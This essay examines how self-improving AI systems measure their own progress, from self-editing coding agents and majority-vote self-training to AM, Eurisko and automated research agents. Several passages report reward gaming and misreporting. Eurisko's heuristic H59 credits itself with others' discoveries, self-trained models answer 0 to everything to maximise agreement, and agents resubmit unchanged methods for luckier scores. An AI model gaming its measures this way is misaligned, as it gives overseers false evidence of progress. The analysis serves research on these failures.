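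The revisions may still have been useful. The instructions asked for general improvements, and a change that helps equally with every failure would show no advantage on the one that prompted it. Early in one run, three different failures led to the same proposal, to let the agent edit a range of lines instead of rewriting whole files. That change could help with many tasks.

On average, though, the revisions achieved little. In the main run on SWE-bench, a typical revision fixed about 7 of 58 tasks and broke about 6 that had worked. The average change in score was 1.1 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 7.2.

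Rong He then asked whether selection alone could have produced the rise to 50%. He simulated the run with revisions whose true effects averaged zero but varied about as much as the real ones. The median best score in the simulated archives was 51%. In another run of the real system, every working version replaced its parent, whether it was better or worse. Without selection, the best score in 80 attempts was only 23.3%, and the simulation of that run gave 24%. Because the simulations used figures from the runs, they show that selection could have produced the rise, but not that it did.

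Selection has a different result here from the one it has with ten worthless revisions, because some of these revisions really helped and others really did harm. Rong He estimates that chance accounts for a standard deviation of about 3.3 points in the measured changes. The real effects then have a standard deviation of √(7.2² − 3.3²), or about 6.4 points. If both follow normal distributions around zero, the share of a measured gain that is real averages

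6.4² / 7.2² ≈ 79%.

A revision that seems 10 points better is then about 8 points better on average, so a system that keeps building on such revisions really improves. But the system may be wrong about why a revision helped. Its record pairs each successful revision with a failure that may have had nothing to do with the success.

Self-editing did seem to have one advantage. When agents edited themselves, 49% of attempts on SWE-bench produced a working agent, compared with 33% when the original agent did all the editing. This left more candidates to select from, but they were no better at repairing the failures that had prompted the edits.

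### When feedback did help

In his own experiments, Rong He found that feedback on a failure can direct a revision toward fixing it. The small language model Qwen3-4B answered 180 reasoning questions while following a short set of instructions. It then received one question it had got wrong, with the correct answer, and rewrote the instructions. With the new instructions, it answered that question correctly 52% of the time, compared with 27% for other questions it had got wrong.

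Yet the overall score fell by an average of 19 percentage points. On average, the revisions repaired about 10 questions and broke about 44:

(10 − 44) / 180 ≈ −19%.

In 58% of the broken cases, the answer failed because the model ran out of space, used the wrong format or left out the answer line. Most of the revisions had reworded or dropped the instruction that controlled length and format. An agent that checked only the question it had just studied would often have seen an improvement.

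Rong He then planted mistakes in the instructions, such as a rule to round arithmetic results to the nearest ten. Many failures now had the same cause, so one edit could fix several. On average, revisions corrected about 21 wrong answers and made about 11 correct answers wrong, which raised the score by just over 5 points.

The model sometimes misdiagnosed its failures. Another planted rule required it to write counts in words, so it answered "five" where the correct answer was "5". None of the 12 revisions made in response to such failures fixed the problem. In six cases, the model attributed the failure to not following the rule, although it had followed the rule exactly, and two revisions made the rule stricter.

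In a second study, Rong He did not let the model edit the format line and measured the results on held-out questions. For each failed question, he compared revisions made after the model saw that question with revisions made after it saw a different failure of the same type. For Qwen3-4B, seeing the question itself raised its repair rate by 20 points (interval 8.5 to 31.8). For Phi-4-mini, another small model, the difference was 7 points, which could be chance. Qwen's held-out score rose by 2 to 4 points when the instructions contained a planted mistake and fell slightly when they did not.

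The largest gains came from an agent that answered questions about a shop by writing short programs. The programs used a shared library of functions with planted faults, one of which made the agent read only the first page of a customer's orders. When the agent saw a relevant failure and could edit only the function responsible, its held-out accuracy rose by 11 points on average, compared with 4 points when it could rewrite everything. The agent gained about 10 points even without planted faults, because it made systematic mistakes of its own, such as comparing dollars with cents. But the experimenters had picked out the right function for the agent, using knowledge it would not have in real use.

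These results suggest that feedback improves an agent when many failures share a cause, the agent can edit that cause, and the edit doesn't change the parts that already work. Locating the cause may matter as much as seeing the failure. After seeing an unrelated failure, Qwen still repaired 65% of the held-out failures caused by the rounding rule when it could edit only the part of its instructions that contained that rule. It repaired 8% when it could rewrite all its instructions.

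### Measuring progress against frozen opponents

In a competitive game, the score also depends on the opponent. If a program and its opponent both change, the program may keep winning half its games whether both improve or neither does. Playing against a fixed opponent avoids this problem.

In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), Arthur Samuel described a program that learned in 8 to 10 hours of machine time to play better than he did. It looked several moves ahead and rated the resulting positions by a weighted sum of features, such as the number of pieces on each side. It trained by adjusting the weights while playing against a stable copy of itself.

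The program could not have discovered from its own play which game Samuel wanted it to learn, because its measure of progress would rise whichever game it was learning. He had to set the sign of the term for having more pieces himself, and he regarded it as part of the instructions that defined the task. With the sign reversed, he wrote, the program would play "give-away" checkers and could only get better at that.

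Beating an earlier copy also doesn't guarantee general progress. As in rock-paper-scissors, version B may beat version A and version C may beat B, while A beats C. This violates Minsky's condition that comparisons be transitive, and a program that played only its latest predecessor would count two improvements and miss C's loss to A. As an outside check, Samuel's program could also follow recorded games, choose its own move at each point and calculate how well its choices agreed with those of checkers masters. *Samuel's Checkers Player*, an encyclopedia entry, reports that the program beat one of America's best players in one game, which is weak evidence of its strength.

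Yang and colleagues built a much larger benchmark of this kind for their game-agent competition of October 2026. It has 12 games from a yearly programming contest at Tsinghua University, with 1,920 archived contest programs as opponents. Each opponent has a fixed *Elo rating*, a number that reflects how often it wins and against whom. A coding agent writes a program for each game and can test it against up to 128 chosen opponents, with replays. It can also have the program rated up to 16 times against all the opponents for that game. The final result is the highest of these ratings.

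Opus 5.5, using the coding tool Claude Code, reached first place in six games. None of the seven systems that Yang and colleagues tested reached first place in the other six, most of which have longer rules.

Because the opponents never change, the ratings can show when a revision has made a program worse. In Dorado, a game about mining gold and recruiting heroes, the model GLM-5.3 raised its program from 41st place to 2nd. One useful change was to stop sending several heroes to the same mine, since their yields aren't added together. Another was to concentrate upgrades on two heroes, which took the program from 14th place to 3rd. Two other ideas would have dropped it to 46th and 43rd, but the agent saw the ratings and went back to its best version, which no model in the harness study had done.

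A reliable rating did not always lead to further progress. Yang and colleagues tripled the number of tests for GLM-5.3 in four of the games where it had fallen short. Its best rating stayed the same in two games and improved in the other two, but did not reach first place.

The choice of practice opponents also mattered. In all three games where Yang and colleagues compared ways of choosing them, practising only against the four strongest programs gave the worst result. An agent that loses every match may get little information about whether it has improved. Studying matches between other programs sometimes worked better than practice. In Miracle, GLM-5.3 placed 15th after studying other programs' matches and 26th after studying its own, but in AntWar it placed 19th after studying other programs' matches and 5th after studying its own.

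The more the ratings vary by chance, the more keeping the highest of up to 16 favours lucky results. Yang and colleagues ran each of the main tests three times and reported the median, which limits the effect of one lucky run but does not remove the bias. The agents also practised against the same programs that determined their final rating, so an agent's program may have exploited fixed weaknesses in those opponents. Testing whether it had learned the game more generally would require withholding some of the archived programs during practice and using them as opponents only at the end.

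## Language models trained on their own majority answer

A language model practising on mathematics problems without an answer key has no external measure of its strength, unlike a game program that can play against archived opponents. One way to train the model anyway is to treat its most common answer to each problem as correct.

In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained language models on their own majority answers. They called this test-time reinforcement learning, because the model trains on the same problems it will later be tested on, though without their answers. For each problem, the model writes 64 solutions, with enough randomness that they differ. A program extracts the final answer from each solution and finds the most common one. It then takes 32 of the solutions and gives each a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the most common answer, and 0 otherwise. A reinforcement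 learning algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the rewarded solutions more likely. The updated model then writes new solutions, and the program finds the most common answer again.

The unstated objective is to answer correctly, but the training signal is agreement with the majority of the model's own answers. Training uses no outside information about which answers are right.

### Two answers and five samples

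Suppose a problem has two possible answers and the model answers it five times, each time with a 60% chance of being right. The majority is right if three, four or five of the answers are right, which has a probability of

10(0.6)³(0.4)² + 5(0.6)⁴(0.4) + (0.6)⁵ ≈ 0.68.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula for any number of samples. If each answer has only a 40% chance of being right, the same calculation gives the majority answer a 32% chance, so voting hurts, unlike in the first case.

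The model's reward provides no evidence about which of the two cases holds. In both, the winning answer gets about 3.5 of the five votes on average, for an average reward of 0.70. Each possible split of the votes also has the same probability in both cases, so the likelihood ratio is always 1.

Training on the majority answer raises accuracy when that answer is right and lowers it when it is wrong. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) shows that an idealised update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by a fixed factor. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which normally come from checking answers against a key.) Suppose the factor is 2, and the model takes enough samples that the vote always picks the answer it favours. The probability of that answer then rises from 60% to 75%, 86% and 92% over three updates. Accuracy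 rises from 60% to 92% if the favoured answer is right, but falls from 40% to 8% if it is wrong and all the other answers are right. The reward rises identically in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that the probability of the favoured answer approaches 1 in either case.

Taking more samples doesn't help a model that favours the wrong answer. With 101 samples instead of five, the majority is right about 98% of the time in the first case, where the model favours the right answer, and 2% in the second, where it favours the wrong one. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates errors due to chance in sampling, which shrink as the sample grows, from errors that the model favours. Rerunning a coding agent's lucky revision would show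 that its result was due to luck, but another vote by a model that favours the wrong answer would usually produce the same mistake.

### The reported gains

Zuo and colleagues nevertheless reported large improvements. The table gives the percentage of single answers that were correct before and after training. The first three benchmarks contain mathematics problems, and GPQA contains multiple-choice science questions.

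| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one benchmark also raised its scores on the others. On MATH-500, it scored almost as well as it did when trained on the same problems with the true answers. After training, a smaller version of the model scored more than 20 points higher on AMC with single answers than it had with majority votes before training.

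Some of the improvement probably has little to do with mathematics. Before training, the small model solved 26% of the easiest MATH-500 problems but 36% of the medium-difficulty ones, so something other than mathematical difficulty was holding it back. Its solutions to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens (words or parts of words), with a limit of 3,072. Training cut the average to 624 and raised accuracy to 71%. The model may partly have learned to finish its solutions and state the answer in the expected form.

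### When errors are scattered

Training pushes a model toward its current majority answer on each problem, yet the model can end up better than its own votes. Zuo and colleagues explain this by noting that wrong answers often differ from each other. Suppose the right answer is 7, and the model's ten answers are three 12s, one 7 and six different wrong numbers. The vote picks 12, but the six other wrong answers still correctly get a reward of 0. Only the 12s and the 7 get the wrong reward. At the start of training on AIME 2024, the majority vote of Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right on 37% of the problems, yet 92% of its rewards were right. If a problem has only two possible answers, all the wrong answers are the same, so a wrong vote makes every reward wrong.

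The 92% is less reassuring than it looks. In the example, only the answers of 12 earn a reward, and the one correct solution earns nothing. Training on that problem alone would teach the model to answer 12, no matter how many of the zero rewards were correct.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, offer a better explanation, which is that each update to the model's weights combines changes from many problems. In batches of 64 to 128 problems, a problem's own rewards accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to it. Correct votes change the weights partly in a common direction, so their effects add up, while the effects of wrong votes mostly cancel if their directions are unrelated. With B problems in a batch, the common effect grows in proportion to B and the combined effect of the unrelated changes only in proportion to √B, so going from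 64 problems to 256 halves the relative size of the error.

Wilson and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-1.7B-Base by corrupting rewards based on true answers. They compared the direction of the resulting update with the correct one, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Reversing up to 30% of the rewards at random left the score at about 1. Reversing 20% by a rule that penalised the longest correct solutions and rewarded the shortest wrong ones reduced it to 0.29. Reversing about 30% by the same rule reduced it to −0.13, so the update pointed slightly away from the correct direction. Majority voting scored 1.00, so its errors behaved like the random ones.

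The same mechanism could explain how a model corrects its own majority answers. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 20 steps and examined the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500, which were not part of its training. The majority answer was wrong on 66 of these before training and became right on 13 of the 66, about three times as many as would change from wrong to right if the unchanged model were simply sampled again.

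Agreement is therefore informative when a model's mistakes are specific to each problem, but it should fail when the model makes the same mistake on many problems, such as always forgetting to convert minutes into hours. Wilson and colleagues also expect trouble when a model trains on the same problems repeatedly. Even in their favourable case, true answers helped more than voting. After 20 steps, the accuracy of the majority answer on MATH-500 had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% with voting and to 84.5% with true answers.

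### What happens when training continues

In longer runs, accuracy eventually collapses. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by majority vote on DAPO, a set of 17,398 competition problems. The model's accuracy on other benchmarks roughly doubled, at first rising about as fast as it did in training with the true answers. It peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell steeply, just as the reward jumped. The model had begun to respond to every problem with almost random text followed by the same final answer.

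A model that gives the same answer to everything always agrees with itself, so it earns the maximum reward for agreement without solving anything. This is *overoptimization*, which means optimizing a proxy so far that performance on the objective it stands for begins to fall.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) includes two examples from a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, after 846 training steps on science problems. Asked how to prepare a sugar solution, the model correctly calculated that it needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave its final answer as 0. In the other example, it derived the right formula for the top speed of a wheel and again answered 0. Both solutions earned full reward. In these cases, at least, the model could still solve the problem but no longer gave the solution as its final answer.

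He and colleagues found the same rise and fall with five different rewards that a model can compute for itself, although the models failed in different ways. Rewarding solutions the model gave a high probability made its answers too short, and rewarding low uncertainty at each word made it repeat itself. Models trained by voting were among the slowest to deteriorate. Even with the most stable settings the researchers could find, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

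He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base by majority vote for 600 steps on problem sets of different sizes. The model remained stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. They then chose 32 problems on which its majority answer was nearly always wrong. Training on these made the model more certain of its wrong answers, but its scores on AIME 2024 and AMC improved.

These results are somewhat at odds with the expectation that repetition is dangerous, because a model trained on 32 problems saw each of them 600 times. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that small sets may be safe because once all the solutions to a problem agree, they earn the same reward, and the model stops changing.

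Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains why large sets are different. Some parameters affect only one problem, while others push the answers to every problem in the same direction, for instance toward 0. If there are N problems, the parameters specific to each one get only 1/N of the training, so the model takes longer to settle on separate answers. The shared parameters get a signal from every problem at once. As long as the model is undecided, a small shared push tends to grow, and with more problems it has longer to do so. In Ding's model, collapse begins at about

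N = ln(1/δ) / (λ²G)

problems. Here δ is the initial size of the shared push, λ is how strongly it affects each answer, and G is larger when the model starts out less confident. Doubling λ cuts the critical number to about a quarter. In a small Transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, removing the shared direction prevented collapse and restoring it brought collapse back. Ding didn't test this on a large language model.

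Ding's account and that of Wilson and colleagues can both be right, because they describe different stages of training. A shared error can be too small to matter in a single update but still accumulate over hundreds of updates. Over the nine steps that Wilson and colleagues checked, the errors of successive updates already added up slightly faster than unrelated errors would.

### Early warnings and stopping rules

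The model's reward is a poor guide to when to stop training, since it rises whether accuracy is improving or falling. A sudden jump in reward is a useful warning, but in the runs of Shafayat and colleagues it came after the collapse had begun.

They had more success with a small held-out test. They set aside 1% of DAPO, about 170 problems with known answers, and stopped training when accuracy on these problems peaked. Accuracy on the other benchmarks was close to its best at the same step. So a fairly small amount of outside information, which the model could not have supplied, was enough to decide when to stop.

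Shafayat and colleagues also tried two remedies that need no true answers. One was to use the original model's votes as a fixed answer key. This made training much more stable, with similar accuracy, because a model can no longer get a high reward by answering 0 to everything when the key doesn't change. Wilson and colleagues found a drawback in their own experiments, where the original model's votes were nearly as accurate as the current model's but moved the model much less in the right direction.

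The other remedy was to train only on the one-third of problems where the model's answers agreed most. Accuracy kept improving over three passes through these problems and reached about the level achieved by training on all of DAPO with true answers. Presumably, the majority answer is usually right on these problems. The method helps less with problems the model finds hard, where improvement would be most valuable.

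*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) reports that the accuracy of the votes declined steadily before performance dropped sharply, and that training remained stable when the wrong votes were left out. The decline is a warning sign, but detecting it requires an answer key. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes two measures that need no key: the share of votes for the leading answer and how often the leading answer has recently changed. These show whether a vote is settled, but not whether it is correct. In the example with two answers, both measures would behave the same way whether the model was 60% or 40% accurate.

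Other methods reduce the influence of doubtful votes. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards an answer only if it has a large share of the votes and a clear lead. Wang and colleagues make smaller updates when the vote is split, and their method matched or beat the strongest competing method in 24 of 30 comparisons. Both methods give some protection against a majority that arose by chance, but neither can detect an error when the model is confident in it.

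He and colleagues define the "Model Collapse Step" as the training step at which fewer than 1% of the rewards are correct. Among seven models, those that took longer to collapse also tended to gain more from later training with true answers. The measure could help a developer choose a model to train, but not decide when to stop training, because the model has already collapsed by that step. He and colleagues say that the measure needs no true answers, but calculating the share of correct rewards does require them.

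To catch a confident error, the model needs evidence beyond its repeated answers. *Co-rewarding* (2025) checks them against the model's answers to a rephrased version of the problem. With this check, voting accuracy stayed stable in three models where it fell sharply under ordinary voting. Rephrasing can expose a mistake caused by the wording, but probably not a misconception that persists however the problem is worded. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks solutions with an outside tool, so a wrong answer can be rejected even when it is popular.

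### Whether models judge better than they produce

A model can read a solution and judge whether it is right, instead of counting answers. This helps if the model is better at judging solutions than at producing them, a difference known as the *generation-verification gap*. Suppose 40% of a model's solutions are right, and it approves 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Of every 100 solutions, it approves 32 right ones and 24 wrong ones, so 57% of the approved solutions are right. If it approved right and wrong solutions at the same rate, the figure would stay at 40%.

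Early evidence was discouraging. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang and colleagues reported that models could not correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. In *Mind the Gap* (2024), Song and colleagues measured the gap between how well a model verifies answers and how well it generates them, and argued that a model's ability to improve itself depends on this gap.

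*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) describes two methods, SCoRe and S²R, that use reinforcement learning to train models to correct themselves. According to *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), a model that gets better at solving problems doesn't automatically get better at checking its solutions, even on the same task. However, training a model only to check its solutions also made it better at producing them. Checking is thus partly a separate skill from solving.

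Self-correction without special training remains unreliable, at least in small models. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) reports that accuracy was lower when self-correction was longer, both in models trained to follow instructions and in models trained to reason. This doesn't prove that the extra checking lowered accuracy, because models may write more on harder problems.

He and colleagues tested self-judgement as a reward, using a number puzzle called Countdown. The player might have to make 42 from 3, 5 and 9. Finding (5 + 9) × 3 takes some searching, but checking it takes one line of arithmetic. Two small models wrote solutions, judged them and trained on their own verdicts. After about 200 steps, the models began to produce wrong solutions that passed their own check. The verdicts became less accurate, then recovered. The true accuracy of the solutions kept rising and ended well above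 the level reached by rewarding low uncertainty. A version of the smaller model trained to follow instructions improved from just over 60% accuracy to more than 80%. The original version, without instruction training, succeeded with only one of the two prompts that asked for a verdict, so the wording of the check mattered even here.

Countdown is an easy case because the puzzle comes with a test for a correct answer, like the problems Newell and Simon had in mind. A question such as who invented a particular machine comes with no such test. If the model has learned the wrong name, it will probably mark that name as correct when it checks its own answer.

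## Programs asked for interesting results: AM, Eurisko and today's research agents

Judging whether a program has found something interesting in mathematics is harder than checking whether a model has named the right inventor, because nobody can list the interesting results in advance. Douglas Lenat wrote a program to find such results, called AM, as a doctoral student at Stanford University. He presented it at his oral examination, in *Discovery in Mathematics as Heuristic Search* (Lenat, 1976).

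### Ratings in place of a goal

AM started with some basic concepts from set theory and 243 heuristics. It had no theorem to prove, and used ratings of its discoveries in place of a goal. It kept an *agenda*, a list of possible tasks such as finding examples of a concept or generalizing it. Each task had a numerical rating based on the reasons for doing it. AM took the highest-rated task and applied the relevant heuristics, which could create new concepts and add new tasks to the agenda. Lenat and Brown write in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* that some heuristics guided AM toward promising topics, and others rated its discoveries for usefulness and "interestingness".

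*EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) gives an example of how AM made a discovery. Suppose the top task is to generalise the concept "set of sets". AM stores the concept as a two-line Lisp program, which checks that something is a set and that each of its members is also a set. AM replaces "set" with "list" in both checks, so the program now accepts any list whose members are all lists. AM treats the new program as the definition of a new concept and creates an entry for it. Later tasks look for examples of the concept and for patterns among them. Other heuristics rate these findings, and a high rating leads AM to spend more time on the concept.

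AM went from sets to arithmetic by steps like these. But its ratings came from rules that Lenat had written, so a high rating showed only that a concept fitted his idea of what is interesting. In ARC-AGI-3, reaching the next level confirms that a player was right, but AM had no such confirmation.

### Heuristics that change heuristics

Lenat's next program, Eurisko, treated its heuristics as concepts, so it could examine and change them like any other concept. Every concept had a rating from 0 to 1,000, called its Worth, which rose or fell with the concept's results.

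One heuristic, H12, had often been successful, so Eurisko tried to generalise it. H12 applied only when several conditions were all true. Eurisko replaced "and" with "or", so any one of them was enough. The new version applied much more often but was useful no more often than before. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake, such as never replacing "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions. Since most of these rules were probably too sweeping, Eurisko followed each one only some of the time and recorded how well it worked. It eventually kept two of them, one with modifications.

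This method depends on the records being accurate. Another heuristic, H59, soon reached a Worth of nearly 999, and at first Lenat couldn't see why. He found that whenever Eurisko made a conjecture with a high rating, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

Suppose an ordinary heuristic makes ten conjectures, of which three are good. H59 makes none, but adds its name to the three good ones. The records then show a success rate of 30% for the ordinary heuristic and 100% for H59. Switching H59 off would have exposed the error, because Eurisko would have made the same conjectures without it. Lenat found this hard to prevent, because the heuristics could also edit any safeguard he added. He finally moved a small part of the program into code that Eurisko could not change.

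Eurisko's best-known success was in the war game Traveller, where simulated battles gave it a clearer test than its ratings did. Players had a trillion imaginary credits to spend on a fleet of spaceships. Eurisko designed fleets, made them fight each other and turned the differences between winners and losers into design rules. Its fleets won the American tournament in 1981 and again in 1982, after the organisers changed the rules.

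Even with this test, Eurisko could attribute a result to the wrong cause. Over dozens of battles, the Worth of energy guns fell from 500 to 100 because ships could carry enough armour to be immune to them. Eurisko instead produced the rule that a weapon that can't hit anything at one range is probably not worth having in large numbers. Lenat thought this was a good rule, but it didn't describe the main reason energy guns had failed.

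The victories are also weak evidence that Eurisko could judge its own progress. After every 12 hours or so of computing, Lenat removed heuristics he considered wrong and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself about 60% of the credit for the first win.

### Why the two programs stalled

In mathematics, Eurisko considered about a thousand new concepts in 500 hours and found 200 of them interesting, and people later agreed. Eleven were valuable new heuristics, but none was a powerful one specific to set theory or number theory. AM had stalled earlier, apparently for a similar reason. Lenat and Brown write that it could not discover powerful new heuristics for the fields it opened up.

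Lenat came to think that AM's early success had been partly luck. AM made small changes to short Lisp programs, and Lisp is so closely related to mathematics that the changed programs often defined meaningful concepts. As AM built on its discoveries, its definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and changes to them became less likely to produce anything useful. Even an accurate rating would have shown only that the new concepts were getting worse, not that the way AM wrote them down was the cause.

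Eurisko had this difficulty from the start, because many of its heuristics were more than a page long. When Lenat let the heuristics modify each other, the results were terrible "time after time". Over six years he divided the heuristics into many small labelled parts, reducing the average piece of code from 60 lines to 3. Eurisko then produced useful heuristics much more often. Lenat admitted that his explanation was somewhat circular, because he had drawn it from the successes and failures it was supposed to explain.

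Others doubted that the published work explained why AM had succeeded. Ritchie and Hanna (1984) argued in *AM* that the program's techniques were obscure despite its impressive performance, and that such programs gave other researchers little to build on. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a success for its novel behaviour but a failure of method, because nobody had run follow-up studies to find out what caused its successes and failures. Haase observed in *Discovery Systems* (1987) that no generation of automated super-mathematicians had appeared.

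These criticisms also apply to AM's judgement of itself. If its author and readers couldn't establish which parts of AM produced the good results, AM could hardly have done so from a rating of interest.

### Research questions without a measure

Today's research agents can read the literature, write code and run large experiments, but they still have to judge which results are worth having. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the central questions of two unpublished papers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model that makes predictions from tables have changed in character.

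For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had to write a paper good enough for a leading AI conference. It had six days, $3,000 to spend on the language model, additional credit for experiments and full access to the web. Researchers supplied the questions from their own papers, without hints, and reviewed the results. Those papers weren't public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers.

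The agents had been told that reviewers would grade the papers, and they had the conference's review form, but they lacked the experts' sense of what evidence would answer the question.

The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. People intervened to fix a bug in the harness, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. The reviewers found the agents' initial ideas reasonable and some minor results interesting.

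Even so, they rejected both papers, giving the personas paper 2 out of 6 and the tables paper 1 out of 6. The agent studying personas had apparently hand-picked the main traits it tested, and its measures may have been circular. The agent studying tables had tried a few signals from inside the model without success and concluded that no such signal would work, which the reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called "a huge leap".

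The agents were better at assessing their work than at acting on the assessments. Each agent could send its paper to a separate AI reviewer that saw only the finished document and the review form. This reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it found many of the faults that the experts later found. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, but they didn't start again with a better design. They also gave too much weight to an outside AI tool that had recommended accepting early drafts.

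Both agents had plenty of time to change direction. The one studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours and never went back to looking for a method that worked. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

The AI reviewer's rejections don't show that it could recognise good research, even though the agents couldn't produce any. A reviewer that rejected everything would have given the same verdicts, as Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge. The reviewer's written comments are better evidence of judgement because it identified real faults, but it listed the serious ones among many small ones. An agent could read all the comments and still not know which fault would get the paper rejected.

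When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the study of tables with GPT-5.6 Sol and Codex, the agent spent its entire budget in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It improved on the earlier attempt by finding a real dataset, but its experiments were again too small and it made no new contribution.

Two questions are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers. They may have preferred their own approaches. Some of the organisers were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. The instructions required a paper and gave the agents no way to report that they hadn't found enough to publish, which may have encouraged them to present weak negative results as findings. These problems make the study a poor guide to how often agents fail, but they aren't a reason to dismiss the specific faults, many of which the agents' own reviewer had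 also identified.

### Research with a measure

Opus 4.8 did much better at research in which it received a score for how well each idea had worked. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a project at Anthropic in which automated researchers tried to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models. These included deception and *sycophancy*, which here means giving in to a user's mistaken belief.

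Five agents worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours, sharing their code and results. An agent proposed a training method, trained the small model for about 30 minutes and received its scores on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method had achieved:

(score after training − score before) / (1 − score before).

If a model behaved well 60% of the time before training and 80% afterwards, it had closed half the gap to 100%. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares across the benchmarks (the nth root of the product of n shares). A method that closes 50% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third has an ordinary average of 33% but a geometric mean of zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by improving only the easiest benchmark. A method was also disqualified if it clearly damaged the model's general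 abilities.

To check whether the gains were real, Chen and colleagues tested the methods on a benchmark that they never mentioned to the agents. The highest-scoring method improved performance on it for all ten behaviours. Selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. In most cases they reduced bad behaviour in Petri, an automated audit designed to provoke it in conversation. The variety of measures mattered, because the improvement didn't carry over when the agents could optimise only one benchmark.

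Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety. The ideas covered seven of the behaviours, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the people had up to eight hours to write down an idea and never saw how it performed, while the agents could revise theirs after every score. Chen and colleagues therefore say they do not treat the result as a direct comparison.

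Another reason for caution is that the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored methods, so part of its score is probably luck, as with the best of ten worthless harness revisions. Chen and colleagues also caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a luckier score. They excluded these attempts.

In one experiment, two additional agents could pursue only ideas that a language model judged sufficiently novel, a measure rather like AM's rating of interest. Their winning methods were more novel and did at least as well on the benchmarks. In the Petri audit, however, the novel method was much better at reducing power-seeking and worse at reducing sycophancy. Requiring novelty led the agents to ideas they would otherwise have missed, but it didn't show which of those ideas were good.

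Chen and colleagues then had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, this version scored 65% on Petri, compared with 72% for the released model. This is weaker evidence than the held-out results, because Sonnet 5 had been optimising the Petri score.

All these successes depended on someone having already defined the bad behaviour and built a test for it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers research whose results are hard to check. The main risk it describes is that agents could produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither they nor their supervisors notice. A developer would then be confident that a new model was safe when it was not.

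### Letting proxies vote

A research program could use many imperfect measures if no single one captures what makes a result good. In *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization*, Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra (2026) had language models propose both solutions and ways of scoring them. Each scoring rule is a proxy for the real goal, and it gets more weight if it tends to agree with the others.

First, every proxy ranks all the solutions from best to worst. For each pair of proxies, the system calculates *Kendall's τ*, the share of pairs of solutions that the two put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. The weight of proxy i is proportional to

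max(mᵢ, 0) × 0.9^(age of the proxy),

where mᵢ is the median of its τ values with all the other proxies, and age counts the rounds since the system created it. The system scales the weights so that they add up to 1. A solution's final score is the weighted average of its ranks, with 0 for first place and 1 for last, so lower is better.

Suppose there are three new proxies. The τ between the first and second is 0.6, between the first and third 0, and between the second and third −0.4. Each proxy has two τ values, and the median of two numbers is their average, so the medians are 0.3, 0.1 and −0.2. The first proxy gets 75% of the vote, the second 25% and the third nothing. A solution that the first ranks best and the second ranks worst scores 0.25.

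A further language model, the *meta-agent*, reviews the proxies from time to time and can raise or lower their weights.

Zhang and colleagues used the system to design programs for 3-SAT, a type of logic puzzle. The program has to set many variables to true or false so that they satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three variables. The researchers wanted programs that could solve large puzzles, but testing on those is slow. A program that is fast on small puzzles may be hopeless on large ones, so the choice of proxy test matters.

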